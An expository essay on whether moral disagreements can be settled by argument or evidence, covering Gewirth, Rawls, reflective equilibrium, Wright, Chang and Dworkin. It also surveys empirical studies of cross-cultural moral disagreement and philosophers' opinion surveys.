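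David Enoch objects that somebody might not care about being an agent. According to Beyleveld, Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is just like an agent except that he lacks the aims or commitments that constitutivists say every agent must have. If Korsgaard tells him that he isn't really acting, he can answer that he is happy to do something very similar instead. To show that he ought to be an agent, she would need a reason that doesn't come from the nature of agency.

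Constitutivists can reply that nobody can opt out of agency, since even asking for a reason is something agents do. But a prisoner whose guards force him to play chess may have no reason to care whether he wins, even though players are supposed to try for checkmate. Similarly, the fact that people can't avoid being agents doesn't show that they have reason to be good ones.

Beyleveld thinks the objection doesn't apply to Gewirth's argument, because Gewirth defines an agent simply as someone who pursues purposes by choice. A shmagent also does this, so he is an agent whether or not he accepts the PGC. If the proof works, he contradicts himself when he rejects the PGC, and he can't coherently ask for a further reason to accept it. Enoch could still ask why the shmagent should mind contradicting himself. But a person who doesn't mind contradictions can reject any proof in geometry too, and nobody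 concludes that geometry can't be proved. Since people who reason well do mind contradicting themselves, Enoch's objection is a bigger problem for the claim that morality binds everyone than for the claim that argument could decide moral disputes.

### What the proof would decide

Suppose the proof works and everyone accepts the PGC. People's rights can still conflict, so Gewirth ranked the goods that agents need by how necessary they are for action:

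| Level | What agents need it for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | Acting at all | Life, health, food, shelter |
| **Nonsubtractive** | Keeping their present ability to achieve their purposes | Safety from theft, slander and broken promises |
| **Additive** | Increasing that ability | Education, income, self-esteem |

When rights conflict, those to basic goods take priority over those to nonsubtractive goods, which take priority over those to additive goods.

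Suppose poor residents of a town are dying of infections that a doctor could treat, and the council wants to tax the richest residents to pay for a clinic. The rich have a right to their property and the poor have a right to life, but life is a basic good and property is a nonsubtractive one, so the tax is justified. It would be justified even if the taxpayers outnumbered the patients, because the ranking depends on what each person needs to act. If the PGC is correct, people who think that taxing the rich to help the poor is always wrong are mistaken.

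The council would still need to establish whether the clinic would save lives, whether the patients could get treatment by their own efforts, and whether the tax would deprive anyone of something as important as what the patients would gain. People who accept the PGC could disagree about these facts, but their disagreement would be technical.

The ranking is less helpful when the council has to compare a small risk to life with a large loss of something else. Suppose the clinic is open, and the council could close the town's only school to pay for a scanner that would save one life every fifty years. If life always comes first, the council should buy the scanner and keep buying such equipment until it has no money for anything else. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how much education to give up for a given reduction in the risk of death, which the ranking doesn't specify.

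According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the PGC supports taxing the wealthy to give poor children a basic education. But education is an additive good and property a nonsubtractive one, so a strict ranking, which puts nonsubtractive goods first, would seem to favour the taxpayers. A defender could say that nobody can act effectively without some education, or that a modest tax hardly reduces a rich person's ability to achieve her purposes. Both answers are reasonable, but they require a judgement about how much each good matters to a particular person.

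Gewirth accepted that his principle doesn't settle everything. He thought workers should control the firms that employ them, but recognised that his case depended on assumptions about matters such as motivation and productivity. He also recognised that there might be rational arguments for quite different arrangements.

People who accept the proof also disagree about whom it protects. Gewirth thought that young children, fetuses and animals have rights in proportion to how close they are to being agents. Capps and Pattinson accept his proof but reject this extension. They argue that these rights can't come in degrees, because only an agent can release others from the duties that go with them. They still think we have duties to protect beings that don't seem to be agents, because we can't be certain that they aren't. Biologists could not settle this disagreement by describing how a fetus develops.

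Ruth and Daniel could both accept the PGC and still disagree about the death penalty. The PGC allows a state to punish murderers, who deny others a right that they must claim for themselves, but the punishment has to be proportionate to the crime. Ruth could argue that only death is proportionate to murder. Daniel could answer that the worst crimes should get the heaviest penalty, but that it needn't be death. The ranking of goods doesn't help them, because life is at stake on both sides.

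Daniel might appeal to one of Gewirth's own examples, in which terrorists threaten to attack a city with nuclear weapons unless a lawyer called Abrams publicly tortures his mother to death. Gewirth says that Abrams must refuse and isn't responsible for the deaths that follow, because the terrorists freely choose to kill. Daniel could likewise argue that if a state gives up executions to avoid killing innocent prisoners, the murderers it fails to deter are responsible for their murders. Ruth could reply that Abrams is a private citizen, while protecting people from murder is one of the main justifications for having a state. Both would be relying on Gewirth's principle, but they would still have to work out how far a state is responsible for murders it could have prevented.

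## When does a moral question have an answer that inquiry could reach?

Even people who accept Gewirth's proof disagree about what anyone owes to animals. But a moral question might have an answer that good reasoning could reach even if nobody can prove an ultimate principle. Philosophers have proposed several ways of telling which questions have such answers, and these are easier to compare using one example, whether it is wrong to eat an animal that lived well and died painlessly.

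One of Nora's lambs grazes with the flock through the spring and summer, then is killed instantly, without fear or pain, and Nora eats it. Her neighbour Sam thinks she has done wrong. They agree on the facts: the lamb enjoyed its life, it would probably have enjoyed another ten years, and Nora had plenty of other food. They also agree that the lamb had no plans for those years, and that Nora would never have bred it if she hadn't meant to eat it. Sam thinks the ten lost years make the killing wrong. Nora thinks that a short, happy life is better than none, and that the lamb lost nothing it cared about.

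### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the philosopher John Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding, at least in some cases, which of several conflicting interests should prevail. He thought the objectivity of ethics depended only on this, and not on whether values exist as entities, whether emotions cause moral judgements, or how much moral codes vary. He compared his task to working out the rules for weighing scientific evidence, which we do by looking for the principles behind careful people's judgements about what the evidence supports.

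His procedure has four stages:

1. Identify competent judges. They have at least normal intelligence, know the facts, look for reasons on both sides, allow for their own prejudices, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own.
2. Collect their considered judgements. These are verdicts on real conflicts that the judges reach after hearing all sides, feel certain about, and have nothing to gain or fear from.
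3. Find principles that would give the same verdicts if somebody applied them to the same cases.
4. Test whether competent judges accept these principles after open discussion, and whether the principles resolve difficult problems, such as punishment, in a way that nearly all the judges find acceptable.

The judges can also revise their verdicts in light of the principles. In Rawls's example, people often blame someone for a trait he would have had whatever he chose. When reminded of the principle that nobody deserves blame for such traits, they often decide that the principle is right and their verdict was wrong.

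To avoid arguing in a circle, Rawls didn't define competent judges by their moral views, and he excluded verdicts that a judge reached by consciously applying a moral theory. Otherwise a utilitarian could count only utilitarians as competent and then cite their agreement as support for utilitarianism. Rawls claimed to have chosen only traits that help people find things out. Intelligence and knowledge do, but he also required a competent judge to give each person's interests the care she would give her own. The aristocrat who believes that only a few superior people matter would say that this requirement assumes what he denies. Gewirth's objection, that any rule for choosing whose judgements to use contains a moral principle, therefore seems to apply to this requirement.

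The procedure can still settle some questions. Rawls proposed that nobody may override one person's claim for the sake of another's without good evidence that the two seriously conflict. The Inquisition said that heretics caused other people to be damned, but it had no evidence that met ordinary standards, so Rawls concluded that its persecutions were unjust.

The case of the lamb is harder. Rawls says that if a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest don't know, none of their verdicts is a considered judgement. So if competent judges are split over the lamb, they must set those verdicts aside and look to the principles behind the verdicts they share. Suppose they all agree that it is wrong to kill a sleeping adult or a newborn baby, however painlessly. The principle that killing is wrong because it frustrates the victim's plans explains the verdict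 about the adult but not the one about the baby, who has no plans. Sam's principle, that killing is wrong because it takes away a good future, explains both verdicts and implies that Nora is wrong to eat the lamb. The principle that it is wrong to kill innocent human beings also explains both, but it allows her to eat the lamb. The judges would have to discuss which of these two principles is more reasonable, and they might still disagree.

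Rawls's own principles don't help, because they concern conflicts between the claims of persons. He describes an interest as a need, want or liking that somebody has put to the judges as a claim. A lamb has needs and likings but can't make claims. Somebody could make them on its behalf, as people do for babies, but much of Nora and Sam's disagreement is about whether its interests deserve the same hearing.

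Rawls anticipated the objection that no principles would pass all his tests. He replied that only producing such principles could settle the matter, and that he had made only a start.

### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls developed this idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) into what he called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with her considered judgements, looks for principles that fit them, and revises both until they agree. In the "wide" version, which Rawls favoured, she also considers as many rival principles and arguments as she can, including arguments from imaginary cases like Harman's surgeon. She may give up any of her original judgements.

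Suppose Nora and Sam both start out believing that it is fine to eat lamb and that killing is wrong because it takes away a good future. They notice that these beliefs conflict. Sam gives up lamb. Nora decides that the principle applies only to human beings, and looks for a reason why they are special. After years of reflection, they might each reach reflective equilibrium, with a consistent set of views that takes account of every argument the other can offer, and still disagree.

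Many critics of reflective equilibrium have argued that people who start from different judgements will reach different conclusions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that this can happen even to people who start from the same position, because the method leaves them so many choices. When a principle conflicts with an intuition about a case, a person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a computer model of people who handle a series of cases in this way, and the simulated people tended to diverge. Giving them the same intuitions, initial principles and ways of handling conflicts limited the divergence, but they could still end up disagreeing.

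Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, got a more encouraging result from a different model, in which people try to make the following score as high as possible:

*Z* = 0.55*A* + 0.35*S* + 0.10*F*

Here *A* measures how well a person's principles account for her judgements, *S* how much follows from how few principles, and *F* how close her judgements remain to those she started with. One of Freivogel's examples starts with someone who holds three beliefs:

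- A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

The principle that we must let five people die if saving them means killing someone fits the beliefs about the judge and the push, but not the one about diverting the trolley. With these weights, the person adopts the principle and concludes that nobody may divert the trolley. Someone who cared more about keeping her original judgements might have rejected the principle.

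Freivogel ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two starting points for each. The process increased agreement but didn't lead everyone to the same conclusions. Freivogel concludes that the method can justify more than one view, but not just any view.

Neither model shows what would happen to Nora and Sam. The sentences in Freivogel's main simulations had no moral content, and the simulated people never talked to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that when real communities reach a shared equilibrium, they do so partly because their members influence one another. If that influence is only social pressure, a community's agreement doesn't show that the question is decidable.

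The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies to the critics that following the method conscientiously doesn't guarantee that a person's conclusions are justified. When two people reach different conclusions, they can go back to where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better choice. Sam could ask Nora why being human matters so much, and she might find she has no good answer. If neither of them finds a mistake, Scanlon accepts that both views may be equally justified. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it would mean that this method, at least, can't decide whether it is wrong to eat the lamb.

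### Would people agree in better conditions?

David Wiggins said that truth commands agreement in favourable circumstances, by which he meant agreement that people reach because of the reasons for the belief. For example, we can explain why people who can count agree that seven and five make twelve by going through the calculation and pointing out that there is nothing else to think. Wiggins thought we could sometimes explain moral agreement in the same way, such as agreement that slavery is unjust.

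In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams argued that when scientists converge on an answer, the best explanation may be that the answer represents how things are. He saw no coherent hope of explaining ethical convergence that way, at least for very general claims. He accepted that people might come to share one moral outlook, but he thought their history and their need to live together would explain it. He also allowed that people in a close-knit society can have knowledge that they express in their own moral terms, such as "cowardly" or "chaste", but outsiders who never use those terms need not be missing anything about the world.

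Suppose that by 2200 everyone thinks it is wrong to eat lamb. If they think so because factories can grow cheap, delicious meat from cells, and people who have never eaten an animal find the idea disgusting, then their agreement doesn't show that Sam was right. But if they think so because they examined every attempt to explain why human beings are special and found that each one fails by standards Nora herself accepts, then the reasons for Sam's view help explain their agreement. Williams could still deny that they had discovered how things are in the way physicists do. Even if he was right, the question would be decidable if reasons that everyone can appreciate brought about the agreement.

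The philosopher Michael Smith also makes agreement under ideal conditions part of his account of morality. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, meaning that we had all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and reasoned correctly. For Smith, there are moral facts only if all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. He thinks there are grounds for hope that they would, because moral argument has already produced agreement on once-disputed issues such as slavery, but he accepts that the only way to find out is to keep arguing.

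Stevenson would ask why people who share all their beliefs should also share their desires. Smith answers that part of reasoning correctly is making one's desires more coherent, which can create new desires and remove old ones. But Nora and Sam could each make their desires coherent and still want different things, just as they could reach different reflective equilibria.

Derek Parfit predicted in *On What Matters* (2011) that if everyone knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and was free of distorting influences, nearly all of us would have similar enough moral beliefs. He thought so partly because the best versions of three rival theories, including Kant's and a form of utilitarianism, seemed to him to support the same principles. He accepted that if we had strong reasons to expect deep disagreement even in these conditions, it would be hard to keep claiming that we can recognise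 moral truths.

Nobody can put Nora and Sam in ideal conditions to see what happens, and it is difficult even to say which conditions are ideal. If ideal conditions include giving proper weight to animals' interests, Sam is guaranteed to win, which proves nothing. If the conditions include only knowledge, logic and a clear head, it is hard to see why Nora would have to change her mind.

Nora and Sam also have to decide what to think now. Sarah McGrath argues that a belief isn't knowledge if somebody else denies it and we have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that we are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eating meat is one of the issues she has in mind. On McGrath's view, if Sam is as well informed and as careful as Nora, neither of them knows whether Nora did wrong, although one might find out later. In *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*,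 Sampson raises an objection similar to Enoch's. He argues that such arguments undermine themselves because philosophers also disagree about when disagreement should make us suspend judgement. Sampson thinks we probably should suspend judgement on some disputed moral issues, but because the arguments about them are inconclusive, not because philosophers disagree.

### Must someone be at fault?

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), the British philosopher Crispin Wright proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to predict what ideal people would think. A subject has "cognitive command" if we can know in advance that any disagreement in it involves a cognitive fault, such as ignorance, inattention or bad reasoning, unless the disagreement arises because the claim is vague or because people demand different amounts of evidence. The idea is that people who represent the same facts should get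 the same results, just as two thermometers in the same bath should give the same reading. If the readings differ, at least one thermometer must be faulty or badly placed.

Arithmetic seems to pass this test, as Joan and John's calculation suggests, but taste does not. Björnsson's *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk* describes two hungry people who look at the same vending machine and disagree about whether it contains anything tasty. They may disagree only because they like different snacks.

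Wright's example is comedy. Two people understand the same joke and give it their full attention, but only one of them finds it funny. Perhaps neither has missed anything. Wright thought that "that joke is funny" can still be true in a modest sense, if it meets the standards people use when they talk about jokes. But if a subject lacks cognitive command, we have less reason to think that people who talk about it are describing facts independent of their own responses.

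It is hard to find a fault in Nora or Sam without taking a side. If simply having a false belief counted as a fault, any subject with true and false claims would pass the test, including comedy. Sam might say that Nora can't see the value of an animal's life, as some people can't see the difference between red and green. The philosopher William Tolhurst considers a reply of this kind, in which some people have a special ability to recognise moral truth, but says that realists who make it take on a "significant theoretical debt". We can test for colour blindness, but Sam's supposed ability faces McGrath's difficulty about checking who is a good moral judge.

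Björnsson also suggests that Nora and Sam may be trying to answer different questions. Perhaps Sam calls an act wrong if someone who cared about every creature that can feel would object to it, while Nora calls it wrong if it breaks rules that people could agree to live by. Then each could be right about their own question. Even if both said that an act is wrong when it would be condemned in reflective equilibrium, they might disagree about how to reach that equilibrium.

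But people don't usually treat moral questions like questions about snacks. If somebody told Nora that eating the lamb was wrong by Sam's standards but not by hers, she would probably still want to know whether it was wrong. Many realists think the best explanation is that everyone is trying to get the same thing right. However, Björnsson cites studies in which people often said that neither side in a moral disagreement had to be mistaken. He thinks we currently have little positive reason to believe that everyone who makes moral judgements is trying to get the same thing right.

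### Questions without a single answer

Moral realists don't have to claim that every moral question has an answer, since some questions might be too vague to have one. Nora's lamb lived well, but if we imagine it ill for a day, then a week, then a month, at some point it becomes unclear whether it lived well. There may be no exact number of days at which the answer changes, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest.

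However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a difficulty with using vagueness to explain moral disagreement. The fiercest disputes don't seem to be about borderline cases, and if they were, we would expect competent people to notice and become less confident. If Sam thought the lamb was a borderline case, he wouldn't be so sure Nora had done wrong.

Other questions might lack an answer because the values involved are incommensurable, meaning no common unit measures them. The years of life a sheep loses and the way of life a shepherd preserves don't seem to share a unit. But we can often compare things without one. A great composer is more creative than a dreadful painter, although nobody can say by how much.

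The American philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls this relation parity, and says that such options are "on a par". Part of the case for it is the small-improvement argument. Suppose Maya is choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a cellist:

1. Neither career would be better for her than the other.
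2. The legal career would be slightly better if it paid £500 a year more.
3. Even with the extra £500, it would not be better than the career as a cellist.
4. If the two careers had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other.
5. So the two careers were not equally good.

If both careers had been worth exactly 80 points, a pay rise worth a tenth of a point would have made the legal career the better choice, at 80.1 points. But the extra money doesn't settle Maya's choice, so it seems the careers were never equal in value.

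One reply is that one career is better but Maya doesn't know which. The richer legal career, for example, might be better than the cellist's. Chang answers with cases in which people can hardly be ignorant. If neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better to you, and a slightly better coffee doesn't taste better than the tea either, there seems to be no hidden fact about which you prefer. Another reply, which the British philosopher John Broome favours, is that "better" is vague, so it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that one career is better.

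The argument also doesn't show that Maya's careers are comparable at all. Chang argues for that separately. A career as a terrible cellist would clearly be worse for Maya than the law, and it could be improved little by little until it became the career she is considering. Chang thinks that a small improvement can't turn two comparable options into incomparable ones, so the careers must still be comparable at the end. Critics reply that the same reasoning would show that a heap of sand is still a heap when one grain is left, because removing a single grain never seems to make the difference.

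To apply parity to the lamb, we have to compare Nora's options. She could go on raising lambs, or let trees grow on the hillside and eat lentils. The farm gives happy lives to animals that would not otherwise exist, while the woodland shelters wild animals and nobody has to kill anything. Suppose neither option is better, and that letting each lamb live another week would improve the farm without making it better than the woodland. By Chang's reasoning, the two options might be on a par. If they are, and an act is wrong only when some alternative is better, Nora would do nothing wrong by choosing the farm.

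Parity would therefore give the question an answer that people could discover by reasoning. But Sam would deny that the farm is as defensible as the woodland, and he might also think that killing is wrong even when it doesn't make things worse. Parity fits Maya, who can't decide, better than it fits two neighbours who have each made up their minds. If the neighbours' options are on a par, both neighbours have misunderstood how they compare.

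### Is "there is no right answer" a safe default?

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Objectivity and Truth* (1996) that the conclusion that a moral question has no right answer needs as much defence as any other. People often draw this conclusion when neither side can persuade the other. If both sides' arguments seem equally strong, we are entitled to say that we don't know who is right, but saying that neither is right is a further claim, and we need a reason for it.

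In *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, Singh (2020) quotes David Brink's observation that astronomers once disagreed deeply about whether black holes exist, but nobody concluded that there was no fact of the matter. Anyone who had said so would have needed an argument about stars and gravity.

Dworkin also thought that the argument for "no right answer" would have to be a moral one. If there is no right answer to whether eating the lamb is wrong, then it isn't true that eating it is wrong. Nora could reasonably conclude that she may eat it, so a person who said there was no right answer and claimed to be staying out of the dispute would have taken her side.

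This last step needs more argument. If it is unclear whether a man with thin hair is bald, we can refuse to call him bald without saying that he isn't. Similarly, someone might say that eating the lamb is neither clearly wrong nor clearly permissible. Mackie would add that he rejects all moral claims because he thinks there are no objective values, which is a claim about what exists, not about how anyone should act. Critics of Dworkin often draw a comparison with astrology, since we can deny that the planets shape people's characters without doing any astrology.

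Still, both replies accept the burden that Dworkin described. Mackie offered arguments against objective values, and somebody who thinks the question about the lamb is vague or involves options on a par has to explain what makes it so. The accounts have different implications for Nora and Sam:

| Account | What it takes for a moral question to have an answer | Is it wrong to eat the lamb? |
|---|---|---|
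| **Rawls's procedure** | Principles that explain competent judges' shared verdicts also settle this case, and the judges accept the result | Open. The shared verdicts fit one principle that condemns it and another that allows it. |
| **Reflective equilibrium** | People who have adjusted all their judgements and principles accept the same answer | Possibly undecidable. Nora and Sam could each reach a stable view and still disagree. |
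| **Wiggins** | In favourable conditions, the reasons would lead people to agree | Yes, if the case against eating it leaves nothing else to think. Nobody has shown that it does. |
| **Williams** | For an answer like those of science, people would have to agree because of how things are | There is no answer of that kind, even if everyone eventually agrees. |
| **Smith and Parfit** | People would agree if they were fully informed and reasoned well | Unknown, because nobody can create these conditions. |
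| **Wright** | For the question to be fully factual, disagreement about it would have to involve a cognitive fault | Doubtful. Neither Nora nor Sam has an obvious fault that we can identify without taking sides. |
| **Vagueness** | The case is not on the borderline of "wrong" | There is no answer if the case is borderline, but neither neighbour thinks it is. |
| **Chang's parity** | The options are comparable, even if neither is better and they are not equal | No, if farm and woodland are on a par and only choosing a worse option is wrong. |
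| **Dworkin** | Moral argument supports one answer, which may be that no side is right | It depends on the moral arguments. Failing to agree does not show that there is no answer. |

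## How much moral disagreement would survive agreement on the facts?

Nobody can make Nora and Sam perfectly informed and reasonable, but researchers have looked for indirect evidence of whether people like them would still disagree. Some have compared groups that judge the same act differently to see whether they also disagree about the facts. Others have given people evidence or arguments and measured whether their moral views changed.

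People can be persuaded by bad arguments and can stubbornly reject good ones, so whether they change their minds doesn't show whether they had good reason to. These studies therefore help us judge whether evidence can decide value disagreements only as far as they reveal why people agree or disagree.

### The Hopi and their birds

Mackie's argument used the great variety of moral codes that anthropologists have described, but their reports often leave it unclear whether a moral difference comes from different beliefs about the world. The philosopher Richard Brandt therefore did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest, which he published as *Hopi Ethics* in 1954. *As a Matter of Fact* (Doris and Stich 2012) describes one of his main examples. Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. An informant told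 Brandt that nobody objected.

Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why the Hopi tolerated animal suffering that many white Americans would not. He found that the Hopi knew animals feel pain and didn't expect suffering animals to be rewarded in an afterlife. They even seemed to see animals as closer to human beings than the average white American did. Brandt concluded that the two groups differed in their basic attitudes, though he warned that fieldwork of this kind leaves room for doubt.

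The American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams criticised Brandt's conclusion in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). He needed to show that the two groups had the same beliefs about the same act, but what an act means to people depends on many beliefs they may never put into words. An outsider can't easily tell which of these he has missed. Moody-Adams also doubted that a few informants can speak for a whole culture, whose members may disagree.

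She is right that Brandt couldn't check every belief. But this objection applies to any two people who disagree, so it would be stronger if she named a particular belief that might explain the Hopi attitude. A bigger problem for the question of decidability is that Brandt compared people's attitudes without finding out how well they could defend them. A white American who objected to the children's game might have eaten a battery-farmed chicken that evening and struggled to explain the difference. Brandt's evidence suggests that people can agree on the obvious facts and still differ morally, but it doesn't suggest that they would still differ after hearing each other's arguments.

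### Insults in the American South

In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen used regional history to explain a moral difference within the United States. White men in the South are more likely than white men elsewhere in the country to kill somebody in an argument, but no more likely to kill during a robbery. Many of the South's early white settlers came from remote parts of Britain where people lived by herding. Thieves can easily drive animals away, and there were few officials to stop them, so a herder protected his animals by becoming known as a man who answered any insult with violence. Nisbett and Cohen think southerners kept this attitude long after most of them had stopped herding.

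In one experiment, 173 white male students at the University of Michigan gave saliva samples, supposedly to measure their blood sugar. A man working for the researchers then bumped into some of them in a narrow corridor and called them an "asshole". The researchers took more saliva afterwards. Cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose by 79% in the southerners he insulted and by 42% in other southerners. Among northerners, it rose by 33% in those he insulted and 39% in the rest.

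Hormone levels can show that an insult upset someone, but not that he thinks violence would be right. Another experiment came closer to measuring moral judgement. Nisbett and Cohen wrote to hundreds of employers as a job applicant who had killed a man in a fight, after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. They wrote to other employers as an applicant who had stolen a car when his family needed money. Southern employers answered the killer more sympathetically than northern employers did, but both groups treated the thief alike.

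The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that this disagreement would probably survive in ideal conditions. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick 2014) sets out their reasons. Southerners don't seem to be less rational than northerners or to benefit from being quick to fight. The two groups seem to agree about the relevant facts, such as what counts as an insult.

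The claim about the facts is the weakest. Doris and Stich, who argue in much the same way, find it hard to imagine what fact could end the disagreement, but Nisbett and Cohen's own theory suggests one. If southerners believe that a man who ignores an insult will soon face something worse, and northerners don't, they disagree about what deters violence. The philosopher Dan Demetriou doubts that honour norms are mainly a deterrent. In *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014), he proposes instead that realists answer Doris and Plakias by accepting more than one kind of moral value. If he is right, a study of deterrence might do little to resolve the disagreement.

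Other critics question whether there is a disagreement at all. Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, point out that southerners may just be more willing to forgive violence. An employer can sympathise with a man who killed in a rage and still think he did wrong. C. D. Meyers argued in 2013 that the parties to such disagreements share their moral values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, rejects this reply as a defence of realism. The reply also doesn't remove the value disagreement, because two people can both value honour and life and still disagree about how much violence an insult justifies.

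Fitzpatrick's own reply is that southerners and northerners have probably never thought the matter through. He cites psychological research suggesting that most moral judgements are quick, automatic and often emotional, and that people have little insight into what causes them. If so, most people haven't tried to bring their judgements and principles into reflective equilibrium, and we would expect them to disagree whether or not the question has an answer. This is a good reply to the claim that the disagreement is radical, but it gives realists no evidence that reflection would end it.

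Doris and Plakias also reported an unpublished experiment in which the researchers did ask about the facts. Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a town where people will riot, and many will die, unless the authorities punish someone for a murder. The authorities frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, and the Chinese students that it was right. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

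This is better evidence of a difference in values, but Fitzpatrick notices some agreement too. The Chinese students tended to blame the townspeople for the innocent man's punishment, so they apparently thought he had been wronged. The two groups may have cared about both his liberty and the town's peace but weighed them differently. They might also have disagreed about something the researchers didn't ask about, such as whether a town whose courts frame people can stay peaceful for long.

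### Intentions in ten societies

Most people in Los Angeles think it much worse to poison a well on purpose than by accident. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people elsewhere agree. They told stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies, including the Hadza, who are hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and the Himba, who herd cattle in Namibia. The others were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

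In each story, a man hit someone, poisoned a well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions he acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others it was an accident or he had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how severely the community should punish it, and how it would affect the man's reputation. Across all the societies, the odds of judging an act one point more harshly on a five-point scale were about five times higher when it was intentional. But intent made no significant difference overall among the Himba or on Yasawa, in Fiji. Even for theft and poisoning, intent made little or no difference to the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans.

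The societies also agreed on a good deal. People in all ten largely excused a man who hit someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. None of the societies excused a man who hit a weak person because he sincerely believed it was a praiseworthy way to toughen him up. Barrett and colleagues think this may be a sign that people nearly everywhere regard at least some moral claims as objective. But people can refuse to excuse a sincere offender because excusing him would encourage others, so the result is weak evidence that they regard moral claims as objective.

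The study also leaves open why the societies differ. Yasawans have norms against speculating about what other people are thinking. If they believe nobody can know whether a man poisoned the well on purpose, they may disagree with people in Los Angeles partly about what can be known. Holding people responsible for any harm they cause might also keep the peace better in small communities. As Barrett and colleagues point out, even people in Los Angeles punish speeding without asking whether the driver meant to speed. The anthropologist Dan Sperber also says in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* that taking intentions into account can be universal even if people do it in different ways. So the ten societies may share a more basic principle of responsibility and apply it in different circumstances, as societies that differ over polygamy may, but Barrett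 and colleagues did not design their study to test this.

### What philosophers agree about

Few people have thought about moral arguments for longer than philosophers, so if reflection brings agreement, we might expect to see it among them. David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the PhilPapers Survey in 2020, and 1,785 completed it. They could endorse more than one moral theory:

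- **Virtue ethics**, which starts from what a good person would be like, had the support of 37%.
- **Deontology**, on which an act can be wrong even if it has the best results, had 32%.
- **Consequentialism**, which judges acts by their results, had 31%.

They were almost as divided about Sam's view. 48% thought it permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances, and 45% did not. They agreed more about the runaway trolley. About 63% would divert it towards the one person, and 13% would not. When the choice was whether to push the man in front of it, 56% would not push him, and 22% would.

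The philosopher Mark Boespflug (2025) thinks critics have exaggerated how much ethicists disagree. In two surveys, charted on the website *ethics data*, he asked philosophers about roughly a hundred issues. The larger survey had 364 respondents, about nine in ten of them ethicists. They split evenly over moral theories, but a clear majority agreed on most practical questions. Among those who worked on punishment, 85% thought the death penalty should be illegal. Among respondents who took a side, 91% thought abortion should be legal in the first three months, but only 51% thought it should be in the last three. Boespflug then invited 136 ethicists from randomly chosen American universities and colleges, and the 48 who took part gave similar answers, including unanimous condemnation of slavery.

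Philosophers who disagree about ultimate principles often agree about what to do, which is the opposite of what the usual contrast between ethics and science suggests. Boespflug thinks their agreement carries more weight because they reach it from different theories, much as we trust two witnesses more if they haven't spoken to each other. But philosophers choose theories partly by whether they fit verdicts they already accept. If they all grew up with similar verdicts, their theories don't provide independent support for those verdicts.

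Politics might also explain the agreement, since respondents were about ten times as likely to be liberal as conservative. Boespflug replies that a conservative ethicist's politics did not reliably predict her answers, and this is true on some questions. In the larger survey, 80% of conservatives supported background checks for all gun sales. But only 11% thought that abortion should be legal in the first three months, compared with 91% of all respondents who took a side. In the smaller survey, 75% of conservatives thought it should be legal, but there may have been only about four of them, since nearly all their percentages are multiples of 25.

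In Boespflug's larger survey, 78% of the specialists who took a side thought it permissible for doctors to help patients die. *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion* (Gregg, 2024) reports that only about half of American bioethicists thought so in a survey by Leah Pierson and colleagues, the same share as among the public. That survey had 824 respondents, according to *Bioethicists' Perspectives on Ethical Research*. The two groups of specialists answered different questions and have different training, so we can't infer from either figure what well-informed people in general would think.

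Surveys like these can show that ethicists disagree less than their reputation suggests. But a survey that records only answers can't show that a question is decidable, because it can't establish that the arguments led the majority to its view.

### Reading about deterrence

People who disagree about the death penalty might end up further apart after reading the same research on it. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested this in 1979 with 48 Stanford students. Half supported the death penalty and believed that it deterred murder, while the other half opposed it and doubted that it did. Each student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For half of the students, the before-and-after study showed that executions deter murder and the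 comparison of neighbours showed that they don't. For the other half, the results were reversed.

Students on both sides thought the study that supported their view was better and more convincing, even though students with the opposite view criticised its method. After reading both studies, supporters said they favoured the death penalty more, and opponents said they opposed it more. Later experiments suggest that some of this shift was in how the students described themselves. In 1993, Arthur Miller and colleagues found that people reported becoming more extreme, but their attitudes before and after reading did not show a similar change.

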